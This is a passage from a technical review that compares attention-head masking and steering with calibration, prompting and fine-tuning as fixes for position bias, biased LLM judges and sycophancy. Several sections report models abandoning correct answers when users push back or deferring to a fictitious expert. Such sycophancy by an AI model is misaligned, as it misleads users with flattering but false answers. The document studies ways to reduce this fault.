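where $d_i$ is the letter and $o_{I(i)}$ the answer that stands beside it in order $I$. PriDe takes logarithms and averages over the rotations. Each answer stands beside each letter once, so the content term contributes the same amount to every letter, and only the differences between the priors remain.

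For example, a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and after the two answers are swapped, it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The prior is 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. Dividing it out gives the answer that was originally under A a probability of 0.62 in both orders.

PriDe does this for a small set of questions, averages the priors and applies the average to the rest, which need one call each. If the small set has 50 of the 1,000 questions, the total is 1,150 calls. This shortcut depends on the model having roughly the same preference for A on every question.

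CalibraEval targets models that judge which of two texts is better. It learns a mapping from observed to corrected probabilities, chosen to keep verdicts the same when the texts or their letters swap places. Like PriDe, it needs only a small set of questions in more than one arrangement, without the correct answers.

### UniBias: masking heads that always push the same way

Zhou and colleagues set out to beat calibration by removing the bias at its source. Their method, UniBias, masks attention heads and also single vectors in the feed-forward blocks. For heads, it works as follows:

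1. Run the prompt on a support set of 20 training examples per class, and save each head's output at the last token before the answer.
2. Translate each output into label scores with the unembedding matrix.
3. Apply the three conditions for a biased head, each with its own threshold: a high sum of label scores, a bias towards some labels, and low variance between examples.
4. Try many combinations of thresholds, mask the heads that each combination selects, and keep the one that leaves the model's average label scores most even.

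The third test uses each label's standard deviation divided by its mean. The published formula for the bias test sums the labels' signed deviations from their average, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses the deviations' absolute values.

Some of the heads have an identifiable function. In Llama-2 7B, head 29 in layer 16 gave much more attention to the last example in the prompt, regardless of the test review's content, and kept doing so after Zhou and colleagues reversed the examples. Head 19 in the same layer mostly attended to the example whose label matched the review, and its attention alone would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly. Another head favoured whichever option came first, while the feed-forward vectors favoured the letter A, and these two biases together produced what looked like a single preference.

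Zhou and colleagues compared UniBias with the three kinds of calibration on 12 datasets, including film reviews, news topics, logical inference and multiple-choice questions. The prompts contained one example per class. The table gives average accuracy.

| Correction | Data used for tuning | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67.1 | 72.5 |
| Contextual calibration | A content-free input | 68.5 | 73.1 |
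| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| Prototypical calibration | 200 examples per class | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| UniBias, heads only | 20 examples per class | 69.7 | not tested |
| UniBias, heads and feed-forward vectors | 20 examples per class | 70.5 | 75.5 |

The full method beat the best calibration method by 1.8 points in the smaller model and 2.4 in the larger one. Masking heads alone produced most of the improvement over the unedited 7B model, but beat the best calibration method by only one point.

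UniBias's advantage over calibration lies mostly in reliability across tasks. In the 7B model, some kind of calibration matched or beat UniBias on 6 of the 12 datasets, but no single kind did so on all six. Domain-context calibration was the best kind on three of the six, prototypical calibration on two and contextual calibration on one, and each lowered accuracy on at least one other dataset. Prototypical calibration cut accuracy on one set of science questions from 51.9% to 40.4%. Someone who knew in advance which calibration suited each dataset would average 70.1 in the 7B model and 74.7 in the 13B model, within a point of UniBias. On the multiple-choice sets, UniBias barely improved the 13B model, and it led because calibration made the model worse.

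There is also a reason to expect the two approaches to do much the same thing. Suppose a head adds a fixed amount $a_j$ to the score of label $j$ whatever the text, and the rest of the model contributes $u_j(x)$. Then

$$p_j(x)\;\propto\;e^{\,u_j(x)+a_j}.$$

Masking the head removes $a_j$, and so does dividing the probability by a number proportional to $e^{a_j}$. The low-variance test selects heads whose contribution is close to a constant offset, so calibration could cancel their direct effect on the answer if it had a good estimate of that offset. Any further benefit of masking must come from the head's effect on later layers.

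UniBias may have had a better estimate of the model's label bias. Its grid search looks for even label scores on a balanced set of real examples, whereas contextual calibration uses a blank input. Zhou and colleagues use the labels only to balance this support set, and about 40 unlabelled examples per class worked as well on balanced data. The same examples could also be used for a simpler calibration that divides each label's probability by its average over the support set, but they did not test this. Prototypical calibration did worse with ten times as many examples, so more data does not help every method, but finding clusters is harder than taking an average.

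In the most promising result, Zhou and colleagues masked the same eight heads in every task, with no tuning for each one. Average accuracy on six datasets rose from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 72.7% for contextual calibration and 74.8% for the full method. They chose these heads because their own experiments had often identified them as biased, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

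### SteerFair: steering heads without labels

In *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*, Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used steering instead of masking to correct order bias in models that answer questions about images. One of these models, InstructBLIP, answered 61% of two-option science questions correctly with the options in their original order, 84% when the right answer was always A and 38% when it was always B.

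The SteerFair method first writes the bias as a rule, such as "always choose the first option". It attaches answers that follow the rule to unlabelled questions, runs the model on them and records the output of every attention head at the last token. Principal component analysis then finds the main direction of these outputs, which represents the rule. SteerFair repeats this for each position, removes the overlap between the directions and combines them. While the model answers, it subtracts the combined direction from the selected heads, before each head's output matrix passes the result to the residual stream. It then restores the vector's original length.

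Across three models and two of the datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy between option orders fell from an average of 15.6 points to 6.4, while average accuracy stayed at 59.1%. A model can also become more consistent while doing no better than guessing. On yes/no questions about relations between objects, InstructBLIP's spread between orders dropped from 24 points to less than one, but its accuracy was 50%.

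According to the abstract, SteerFair beats a supervised baseline with 100 labels by 10.86 "accuracy points". That figure matches the difference between the two methods in spread between orders, while the difference in accuracy is about two points. The baseline, Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention, also steers attention heads, so this part of the comparison concerns how to find a direction rather than whether to steer.

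Adila and colleagues left calibration out of their main comparison, arguing that it needs several runs for every question and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of options. This is a fair objection to averaging over all orders, but PriDe, which they cite, needs the extra runs only for its estimation set. For yes/no questions, even full averaging takes two runs. SteerFair also worked less well with more than three options, where order averaging needs many runs and a substitute that needs fewer would be most useful.

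### A newer test and a rival from training

Zheng and colleagues tested UniBias, PriDe and CalibraEval on more recent models. They used four benchmarks in which a model judges pairs of answers and three multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran every pair in both orders and every multiple-choice question in all 24 orders of its options. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to change the model's weights.

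It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and makes the model more likely to repeat those that score above the group's average. If a judge always answers "A", its samples are all right when the better text is under A and all wrong when the texts are swapped. In both cases no sample scores above the average, so training does nothing to correct the bias towards A.

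Permutation-aware GRPO pools the samples from all orders of the same question. If $r$ is the score of a sample and $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation over the pool, the training signal is

$$A=\frac{r-\mu_G}{\sigma_G}.$$

A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The method adds +1 if the choice matches those made in other orders and −1 if it doesn't. Ignoring small terms for length and format, the judge that always chooses A now scores 0 in one order and −2 in the other. The pooled scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the normalized signals are +1 and −1, and the model learns to stop choosing A when A is wrong.

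The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven benchmarks, with consistency in brackets. For pairs, consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the pair's order is swapped. For multiple-choice questions, it is the share of the 24 option orders that produce the most common answer.

| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 (43.6) | 66.7 (66.9) | 73.7 (79.7) |
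| CalibraEval | 57.3 (46.8) | 66.6 (68.4) | 74.7 (80.9) |
| PriDe | 61.6 (55.1) | 68.7 (71.3) | 75.9 (82.7) |
| UniBias | 62.9 (62.1) | 65.3 (58.5) | 75.4 (82.9) |
| Ordinary GRPO | 66.1 (74.9) | 70.0 (79.0) | 79.1 (87.2) |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 68.7 (78.3) | 74.7 (84.8) | 79.8 (88.0) |

UniBias no longer has a clear lead over calibration. It did slightly better than PriDe in Llama, clearly worse in the smaller Qwen model and about equally well in the larger one. In Qwen3 8B, it lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with known preferences, from 79.3% to 66.6%, and consistency from 73.8% to 45.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran UniBias themselves, on judging tasks that Zhou and colleagues had not designed it for, so the poor results may be partly due to the adaptation.

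One result suggests a problem with the target of the grid search. On JudgeBench, UniBias made Llama treat the letters A and B more evenly than any other method did, but only 23% of Llama's verdicts stayed the same when the two texts swapped places, down from 35% without the edit. A judge can therefore choose A and B equally often and still reverse most of its verdicts when the order changes.

Training produced the highest averages in all three models, but the models practised the tasks as well as losing a bias, because the training data were exam questions with known answers and human preferences between chatbot answers. Ordinary GRPO, which used the same data and the same reward for right answers, accounts for most of the gain in Llama and the larger Qwen. The prompts also differed, with the unedited Llama answering directly and the trained Llama reasoning step by step. When both reasoned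 step by step, training raised accuracy from 59.6% to 68.7%, a gain of 9 points instead of 16.

Asking the unedited Llama to reason step by step raised its consistency from 43.6% to 66.7%, more than UniBias, PriDe or CalibraEval achieved in the main results. Its accuracy of 59.6% was still below that of UniBias and PriDe. Zheng and colleagues don't make clear which of the two prompts these methods received, so the comparison is rough.

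Their results also include an order-voting baseline, though they present it as a measure of robustness. For multiple-choice questions, they report how often the most common answer over all 24 orders is correct, which is the accuracy a user would get by voting. Averaged over the three benchmarks, voting with the unedited model gave 54.4% for Llama, 64.9% for Qwen3 8B and 74.5% for Qwen3 32B. From single orders, UniBias reached 57.9%, 65.3% and 74.1%, and PriDe reached 56.6%, 64.8% and 75.0%. Either method can therefore replace 24 calls with one at little or no loss of accuracy.

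For judges, swapping is instead useful for identifying which verdicts to trust, and it requires a second call. Unedited Llama gave the same verdict in both orders on only 25% of pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, but 88% of those verdicts were correct. Choosing at random for the remaining pairs leaves overall accuracy unchanged at about 60%.

### Judges swayed by irrelevant notes

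A judge may also react to remarks about an answer that have nothing to do with its quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven models score answers from 1 to 10, with and without such remarks. They tested favourable and unfavourable versions of seven types: the supposed source of the answer (such as GPT-4 or GPT-2), its length, the opinion of earlier reviewers, citations, tone, claims of careful revision, and the author's social identity.

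Unfavourable cues lowered scores in every model, by 0.36 points on average in GPT-4.1 and 0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B. A note that most reviewers had disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points in Llama. Favourable cues had little effect, although a note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered the score by almost half a point. Human raters judged the answers equally good with and without the cues that Xu and colleagues had them check.

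For each type of cue, the researchers took answers whose scores had changed by at least two points and compared the model's internal vectors with and without the cue. The difference gave a direction in the residual stream, so the edit acts on a whole layer's output rather than on selected heads. Adding the direction to an answer without a cue should lower its score, and subtracting it from an answer with a cue should restore the score. The table shows the results of the first test in Llama, as the average shift in the score distribution, in points.

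| Unfavourable cue | Steering | Cue in the text, tuned for strength | Direction of another cue | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author is an extremist | 2.65 | 1.72 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| The claims lack sources | 1.62 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Nobody has reviewed the answer | 1.13 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The random directions had the same length as the real ones and did almost nothing, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the effect. Directions from other cues had between a third and a half of the full effect, so the cues share part of their representation, but each also has its own part. These controls are stronger than those in most head-editing studies, and they make the causal claim convincing.

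Steering in the opposite direction removed 52% to 62% of the shift in scores for three types of cue, and 45% to 54% on answers that Xu and colleagues had not used to find the direction. Having a language model rewrite the answer without the cue removed only 9% to 15%.

That baseline is surprisingly weak. The note about reviewers is a separate sentence at the end of an otherwise unchanged answer, so deleting it restores the original input and score. Weston and Sukhbaatar recovered almost all the lost accuracy with a similar rewrite of users' opinions. Xu and colleagues argue that a real user would not know which cue to delete, but their steering requires the same knowledge because it uses a separate direction, layer and strength for each type of cue. They also steered only answers that had lost at least two points, whereas a judge in normal use would have to steer without knowing which scores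 were wrong.

They did not compare steering with calibration, a panel of judges, or an instruction to ignore such notes. They leave comparisons with other debiasing methods to a separate study and describe steering as a test of causes, not as a proposed remedy. Swapping the order of answers does not apply because the judge sees one answer at a time.

Their measurements still allow some guesses about the methods missing from their comparison. A panel that averaged the scores of all seven judges would lose 0.69 points, the average of their individual losses, which is more than GPT-4.1 loses alone. Averaging cancels errors that differ between judges, but these judges make the same error. Prompting looks more promising. Telling GPT-4.1 to be a very strict judge reduced the effect of unfavourable cues from 0.75 to 0.36 points (0.49 to 0.35 standard deviations), although Xu and colleagues added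 the instruction for another purpose.

The internal vectors may be more useful for detecting biased scores than for correcting them. Xu and colleagues trained a linear predictor to tell from the judge's activations whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not seen in training, it reached an AUC of 0.82, which is the probability that it ranks a random biased score as riskier than a random fair one. Guessing gives 0.5, and GPT-4o mini, reading only the text, reached about 0.63. But GPT-4o mini had no training for the task, whereas the predictor had learned from many of this judge's mistakes. Comparing the predictor with a text classifier trained on the same examples would show how much the activations add.

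### Accuracy and calls

For label and position bias, the evidence that internal edits add accuracy is a lead of one to two and a half points in Llama-2, which did not hold up in the newer models. Edits need fewer calls than averaging over orders, but almost as many as calibration, because tuning an edit takes runs too. On one set of film reviews, the 80 threshold combinations that UniBias tried for feed-forward vectors produced only four different masks. Testing each mask on 40 support examples takes 160 runs, before any search over heads. PriDe needed 150 extra calls in the example above, and contextual calibration needs one. A user who has the output probabilities therefore has little reason to edit the model's internals for these biases, and fine-tuning is a stronger option than either method for a user who can train the model. The question remains open for judges that react to irrelevant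 notes, since nobody has yet compared steering with a direct instruction or with cleanly deleting the note.

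## Head steering against prompting and fine-tuning for sycophancy

At least two studies of sycophancy have compared head steering with a written instruction, a comparison still missing for judges swayed by irrelevant notes. An instruction is an obvious alternative to steering because chat models follow instructions and one sentence can describe the fault. Comparisons of this kind go back to inference-time intervention, the method most head steering derives from.

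### The first comparison, on truthfulness

Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention in 2023 to make models more truthful, rather than less sycophantic. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Their main score counts answers that are both true and informative, so a model can't do well by declining to answer. They also tested two other methods, worked examples in the prompt and supervised fine-tuning, using a few percent of the questions.

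| Correction of LLaMA-7B | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1 |
| Head steering | 43.5 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5 |
| Worked examples and head steering | 51.4 |

In the experiment that made head steering popular, the prompt, a black-box correction, beat steering by six points, and adding steering to the prompt gained only two more. Steering did beat fine-tuning, though with very little training data. Li and colleagues report a larger gain for Alpaca, from 32.5% to 65.1%, but that compares steering with the unedited model.

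### Steering against a system prompt in two small models

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of steering to sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model answers a TruthfulQA question in its own words, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. GPT-4o marks both answers. The flip rate is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after the challenge. Challenges sometimes lead to corrections too. In the unedited Gemma, the answer changed from right to wrong on 21% of all questions and from wrong to right on 11%.

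For each head, Genadi and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm. They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes away from the "giving in" direction. They tried the same edit on the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream, where high probe accuracy was a poor predictor of whether steering would work. The best residual-stream probe in Gemma was 99.6% accurate, but steering there produced a flip rate of 41.2%, slightly above the unedited model's 40.7%.

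Genadi and colleagues compared head steering with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the whole conversation, which asked the model to stay truthful and "not blindly adhere or agree to the user's statements". The table shows flip rates on three question sets, TruthfulQA, MMLU and ARC. For MMLU and ARC, they reused the steering settings that worked best on TruthfulQA.

| Correction | Gemma: TruthfulQA | Gemma: MMLU | Gemma: ARC | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: MMLU | Llama: ARC |
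|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 63.9 | 53.4 |
| System prompt | 40.7 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Heads steered in random directions | 45.1 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
| Heads steered along the probes | 34.4 | 44.4 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 58.8 | 46.7 |

Head steering has the lowest flip rate in five of the six columns, and the prompt's rate is half a point lower in the sixth. The prompt did not reduce Gemma's flip rate. In Llama, steering along random directions cut the flip rate on TruthfulQA by nine points, a third of the reduction from the probe directions, so part of the effect there comes from disturbing the heads in any direction.

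These differences rest on few questions. Genadi and colleagues don't state the size of the TruthfulQA test, but nearly all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 164, which is a fifth of 817. (Some of them are cut off after the first decimal instead of rounded.) On that reading, the results come to these counts:

| Model and correction | Right at first | Of these, wrong after the challenge | Right after the challenge, all questions |
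|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 86 | 35 | 70 |
| Gemma, system prompt | 103 | 42 | 79 |
| Gemma, head steering | 90 | 31 | 88 |
| Llama, none | 85 | 44 | 61 |
| Llama, system prompt | 96 | 36 | 79 |
| Llama, head steering | 84 | 21 | 81 |

In Llama, the flip rates of 37.5% and 25.0% are thus 36 out of 96 and 21 out of 84. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of questions to another, is about

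$$\sqrt{\frac{0.375\times 0.625}{96}+\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{84}}\approx 0.068 .$$

The gap of 12.5 points is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the two that researchers usually require. Gemma's gap of six points is 0.9 standard errors. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, but they come from the same questions, so comparing results question by question would give a more precise test. Steering clearly beats doing nothing in Llama (3.7 standard errors), but not in Gemma, where that difference is also 0.9.

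The prompt raised the number of right first answers by 17 in Gemma and 11 in Llama, while steering hardly raised it. A model that starts with more right answers has more that it can lose, and the flip rate doesn't reflect the gain in first answers. After the challenge, Llama had 79 right answers with the prompt and 81 with steering, a difference that a user who cares about the final answer would hardly notice. Gemma ended with nine more right answers under steering because it corrected more of its wrong first answers after the challenge, 29 against 18 with the prompt. It kept slightly fewer of its right first answers under steering, 59 against 61.

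Head steering also had an advantage in this comparison because Genadi and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the steering strength but used only one wording of the prompt. It isn't clear whether they chose the settings on questions separate from the test questions. In an appendix, they reused the chosen settings on a different split of TruthfulQA with a different judge. Gemma's accuracy after the challenge again rose by about ten points, but Llama's rose only from 36.0% to 39.6%, compared with 37.2% to 49.3% in the main test. They did not try the prompt and steering together, although that combination worked best in Li and colleagues' experiment.

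One result supports a separate mechanism for sycophancy. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along the truthful direction from inference-time intervention, its initial and final answers both became more accurate, but the flip rate hardly changed. An edit that makes a model's answers more accurate therefore doesn't necessarily make it less likely to change them. The top 32 heads for truthfulness and the top 32 for sycophancy overlapped by about a third.

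The printed examples show how narrow the change can be. When asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, the steered Gemma still replies "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and then repeats its right answer. In another example, the steered model repeats the popular misconception that most Greek and Roman statues looked whitish.

### A low sycophancy rate from uninformative answers

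A sycophancy rate can also fall because an edit has damaged the model. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested five models of about 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a fictitious expert's claim that a wrong option was correct. Their sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the model picks the expert's option.

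Their edit acts on the residual stream instead of single heads:

1. Find the five tokens that push the model most strongly towards its answer. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that divides the score of an output among the input tokens.
2. Replace those tokens with a blank token and record how the residual stream changes at the last position.
3. Average this change over up to 50 prompts on which the model sided with the expert.
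4. Add a multiple of the average to one late layer while the model answers, and restore the vector's original length.

The rate fell in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout. The largest drop was in Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 96.1% to 25.1%, and several other models also ended near 25%. Nguyen and colleagues interpret a rate near 25% as meaning that the model no longer defers to authority.

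A much less welcome explanation fits the figure at least as well. Each question has four options, and each of the three wrong ones serves once as the expert's claim. A model that answers at random will pick the expert's option 25% of the time. So will a model that always gives the same letter, if the right answers are spread evenly. A model that ignores the expert and answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly, with its errors spread evenly, should score

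$$\frac{1-a}{3},$$

or about 13% if it knows 60% of the answers. A floor of 25% is what this formula gives for a model with chance accuracy. Always answering with one letter would also explain why two different models reached exactly 24.3%, in three settings between them. The edit makes this plausible, because it adds the same vector, multiplied by five or seven, to every prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report accuracy after steering, and they have no prompt baseline. They chose the layer and strength for each model to minimize the sycophancy rate on 72 of the evaluation prompts. A low rate could mean that the model resists the expert or that its answers no longer depend on the question, and accuracy after steering would show which.

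Their diagnosis of the unedited models is more useful. In four of the five, the words of the claim ("the correct answer is A") accounted for a larger share of the expert's influence when the model followed the claim than when it did not. Placing the claim last in the prompt raised the rate by 3 to 10 points compared with placing it earlier. Someone who controls a prompt's layout could therefore lower the rate a little by moving such claims earlier, without access to the model.

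### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

He and colleagues measure sycophancy and stubbornness together by adding different material to the same question, such as an unsupported claim by the user, a passage that contradicts the model's answer, or both. In one example, the model's original answer is that the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland was built in 1995. The added material is an edited passage that indicates 1987 and a user's report that a professor said 2010. Answering 2010 shows that the model follows pressure, keeping 1995 shows that it is stubborn, and switching to 1987 shows that it updates on the passage.

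The pressure-following rate (PFR) is the share of replies that give the user's wrong answer, over all prompts that contain a wrong claim. The updating rate (UR) is the share that give the passage's answer, over all prompts that contain a contradicting passage. Prompts with both count towards both rates. Selectivity is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Sel}=\mathrm{UR}-\mathrm{PFR}.$$

A model that ignores everything after the question scores zero on both PFR and UR, so its selectivity does not improve.

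In the two-turn version, the model first answers the question, and the user then adds the claim, the passage or both. He et al. compared their attention steering method, SPAE, with the head steering of Genadi et al. and with two system prompts. SPAE weakens attention to the user's claim and also strengthens attention to the relevant words of the passage. One prompt describes Andrew, an independent thinker who relies on evidence rather than social pressure, and asks the model to answer as Andrew would. The other, which He et al. call task-aware, tells the model to answer according to any supplied information, but not to count a report of someone's belief as evidence.

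The table shows their results averaged over five models, from Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.8-27B. The first two columns give the percentage of replies that follow the user, and the last two give the percentage that follow the passage.

| Correction | Follows user, claim alone | Follows user, claim and passage | Updates, passage alone | Updates, claim and passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 33.6 | 78.7 | 35.4 |
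| Andrew prompt | 17.3 | 17.4 | 68.2 | 32.5 |
| Task-aware prompt | 24.2 | 21.3 | 83.8 | 51.4 |
| Head steering | 32.9 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 33.9 |
| SPAE | 23.7 | 10.2 | 76.5 | 64.6 |

The Andrew prompt is the best correction in the table against a bare claim. It halves the rate at which models give in, while SPAE lowers it by about a third. In the two largest models, the prompt also has a lower overall PFR than SPAE (3.1% against 6.5% in Gemma-4-26B, and 3.0% against 3.2% in Qwen3.8-27B). But it makes the models less likely to use a passage, which a test of resistance to pressure alone would miss. In Qwen3.8-27B, the updating rate was 58.3% without any correction, 45.7% with the prompt, and 77.7% with SPAE.

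The task-aware prompt improved both resistance and updating, so prompting doesn't have to trade one for the other. With a passage alone, it beat SPAE in all five models. SPAE's advantage comes entirely from prompts in which a claim and a passage compete, where it updated in 65% of cases, against 51% for the task-aware prompt. That advantage matters because users do mix evidence with opinion, but it doesn't show that attention steering beats prompting in general. He and colleagues also chose SPAE's settings for each model on development questions, whereas they kept the wording of the task-aware prompt the same throughout. They did not test the two methods in combination.

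Head steering had almost no effect. He and colleagues chose its settings, 64 heads and a fixed strength, on Qwen3.5-9B and used them unchanged on the other models, so it may have underperformed on those for lack of tuning. But even on Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered the overall PFR only from 46.2% to 41.0%, while the task-aware prompt lowered it to 30.1% and the Andrew prompt to 19.9%. In Genadi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, head steering outperformed prompting.

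Another experiment shows that choosing heads to resist a user's isolated claims can make a model use evidence less, and that choosing them to accept evidence can make it give in more. He and colleagues tested AutoPASTA, a version of PASTA in which the model marks the words to emphasise. They picked its heads in Qwen3.5-9B three times, using single-turn prompts and different goals. With heads chosen to resist isolated claims, the model followed such claims in 10% of cases instead of 26%. But when a passage accompanied the claim, the same heads made the model follow the user in 33% of cases instead of 23% and use passages less. With heads chosen to accept evidence, the model updated its answers more but also gave in more.

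In this benchmark, "updating" means switching to the answer a passage supports, even though that answer is false. He and colleagues altered the passages to support false answers because they needed an answer that the model would not give by itself. A model that answers 1995 is factually correct but still counts as stubborn. The measure therefore shows whether a model follows a supplied text, which is what a user wants when asking about a document, but not whether it can judge how reliable the text is. Some of the drop in updating under the Andrew prompt may reflect healthy suspicion of the passages.

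### What an attention edit offers over deleting the remark

Gupta and colleagues' patching experiment provides the strongest causal evidence that a few heads carry a user's suggestion into the answer. They also tested whether the same heads contribute to several biases by leaving out one kind of cue when selecting heads. In the two models tested, the selected heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the answer switches that the omitted cue caused. The effect was more spread out across heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed only 44% of switches, compared with 69% or more in three other models.

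The same heads matter less when the model writes freely. On open trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief, patching them restored 16% of the lost answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama 3.1 8B, where patching random heads did almost as well. The heads mattered more when the user challenged an answer in a second turn, where patching them reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama. An edit based on multiple-choice tests could leave much of the sycophancy in ordinary conversation uncorrected.

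Gupta and colleagues also tried an edit that needs no second run. They multiplied attention to the user's remark by a factor $\lambda$ in every layer. Gemma-2-2b picked a wrong option on 84% of questions when the user suggested it, compared with 14% without the suggestion. Setting $\lambda=0.1$ lowered the 84% to 31%, which removed about 75% of the harm. The same setting lowered accuracy after a correct suggestion from 98% to 67%. Accuracy would be 57% if the model ignored the suggestion completely, so the edit removed 76% of the benefit. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 40 questions per test, the edit removed 85% of the harm and 60% of the benefit.

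Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. In Gemma, it prevents at most 53 wrong answers per 100 wrong suggestions and loses 31 right answers per 100 correct suggestions. Even if every prevented error became a right answer, the edit would lower overall accuracy if users were right more than about 63% of the time. This threshold is rough because the two tests used different questions, but it shows why a lower sycophancy rate isn't an improvement in itself.

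Deleting the user's remark has the same tradeoff. Setting $\lambda=0$ returned the model's rate of picking the suggested option to its level without a remark, which deletion achieves without access to the model's internals. Unlike deletion, values between 0 and 1 keep part of the user's influence. But they still weaken right suggestions along with wrong ones, which is the problem with deletion too.

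In Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues reduced attention to the remark to zero and compared the replies with those given after deleting the remark. The replies were identical on 52 of 55 short-answer questions. Their main comparisons included Weston and Sukhbaatar's rewriting method rather than plain deletion. Rewriting resisted pressure about as well as SPAE but cut the single-turn updating rate from 51% to 27% on average, apparently because the rewrites often lost the passage's evidence along with the opinion.

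The score for accurate deletion can still be inferred from their results. Deleting the claim from a prompt that contains a claim and a passage leaves the prompt with the passage alone. In the two-turn test, unedited models updated in 78.7% of cases with the passage alone, while SPAE reached 64.6% with the claim still present. In the single-turn test, the figures are about 58% for deletion and 60% for SPAE. When the prompt contains only a claim, deleting it leaves the plain question, and the benchmark keeps only questions that the model answers correctly in that form.

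Deleting whatever SPAE's extra call marks as pressure would sometimes remove the wrong text. Qwen3.5-9B wrongly marked some text as user pressure in 7% of single-turn prompts that had a contradicting passage and no claim. Deletion would remove that text completely, while SPAE only weakens it. Deletion also discards correct suggestions, but the benchmark can't measure that loss because the model can already answer the questions correctly. Still, on the evidence so far, careful deletion looks at least as good as attention steering in the setting where attention steering did best, though nobody has compared the two on the full benchmark.

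Masking has its clearest advantage over deletion when a head is used to find the remark. One head in Gemma-2-2b attends strongly to the suggested answer. On open trivia questions, Gupta and colleagues masked the six tokens to which this head attended most, and the model answered correctly 88% of the time, about the same as when they masked the exact words of the suggestion (87%). They then did the same on 108 questions without any suggestion. Masking left 84% of the answers correct, while deleting the same tokens left only 19%. A program could therefore mask tokens, but not safely delete them, without first checking whether a remark is present. The model would still lose about one in six of the answers it otherwise gets right.

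Asking the model to reason before it answers is a simpler alternative, but its effect depends heavily on the kind of question. Gupta and colleagues tested it in Tulu-3-8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1. On arithmetic problems, where the model can recompute the answer, reasoning first cut the rate of switching to the user's wrong answer from 84% to 10%. The rate fell only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions, where reasoning gives the model no new way to check a fact.

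### Training selected heads or the whole model

Fine-tuning can also target located heads, as Wei Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. Their method, supervised pinpoint tuning, uses a form of patching to find the components, fewer than 5% of the total, that most affect whether the model gives in to a challenge. It then trains only those components. In their experiments, this reduced sycophancy at least as much as ordinary fine-tuning and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

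This comparison supports choosing where to intervene, but in a different way from the steering experiments. Both corrections are fine-tuning, so the comparison shows that restricting the training can limit side effects, not that an internal edit beats training. Developers can also limit side effects by using LoRA, stopping training earlier, or mixing ordinary conversations into the training data. Because Wang and Veitch succeeded with trained edits at random heads, training an equally large set of random heads is also an important control.

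Gupta and colleagues' results complicate the idea that training should target the heads that carry the bias. In a chat model trained from Llama 3.1 8B, they took six such heads and replaced the weights that determine where the heads attend and what they output with the base model's weights. The chat model still switched to the suggested option 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before the change. So chat training's changes to those weights were not what made the model follow suggestions in conversation. Training the heads towards a new goal might still work.

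The same study shows that fine-tuning can increase sycophancy by accident. After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading suggestion, the base model followed suggestions in chat format on 86% to 94% of the test questions. A version trained on 939,000 examples followed them on 80%. The final reinforcement learning stage of two public training pipelines strengthened the effect of suggestions in 12 of 13 tests. Fine-tuning corrects sycophancy only if the training data reward the model for resisting misleading suggestions.

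Bias-augmented consistency training does this without needing correct answers. Chua and colleagues, who introduced the method, let the model answer a question without the biasing remark, then train it to give the same response when the remark is present. If $x$ is the plain question, $x^{+}$ the question with the remark and $y$ the model's own response to $x$, the training minimises

$$-\log p(y\mid x^{+}).$$

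In GPT-3.5 Turbo, training against one kind of bias reduced biased reasoning by 86% on types of task not included in the training. It also reduced biases absent from the training by 37% on average, which matters in practice because a developer can't list every misleading remark in advance. To meet the same standard, the heads that Gupta and colleagues found would have to yield a usable edit that covers several biases at once, not just a successful patch.

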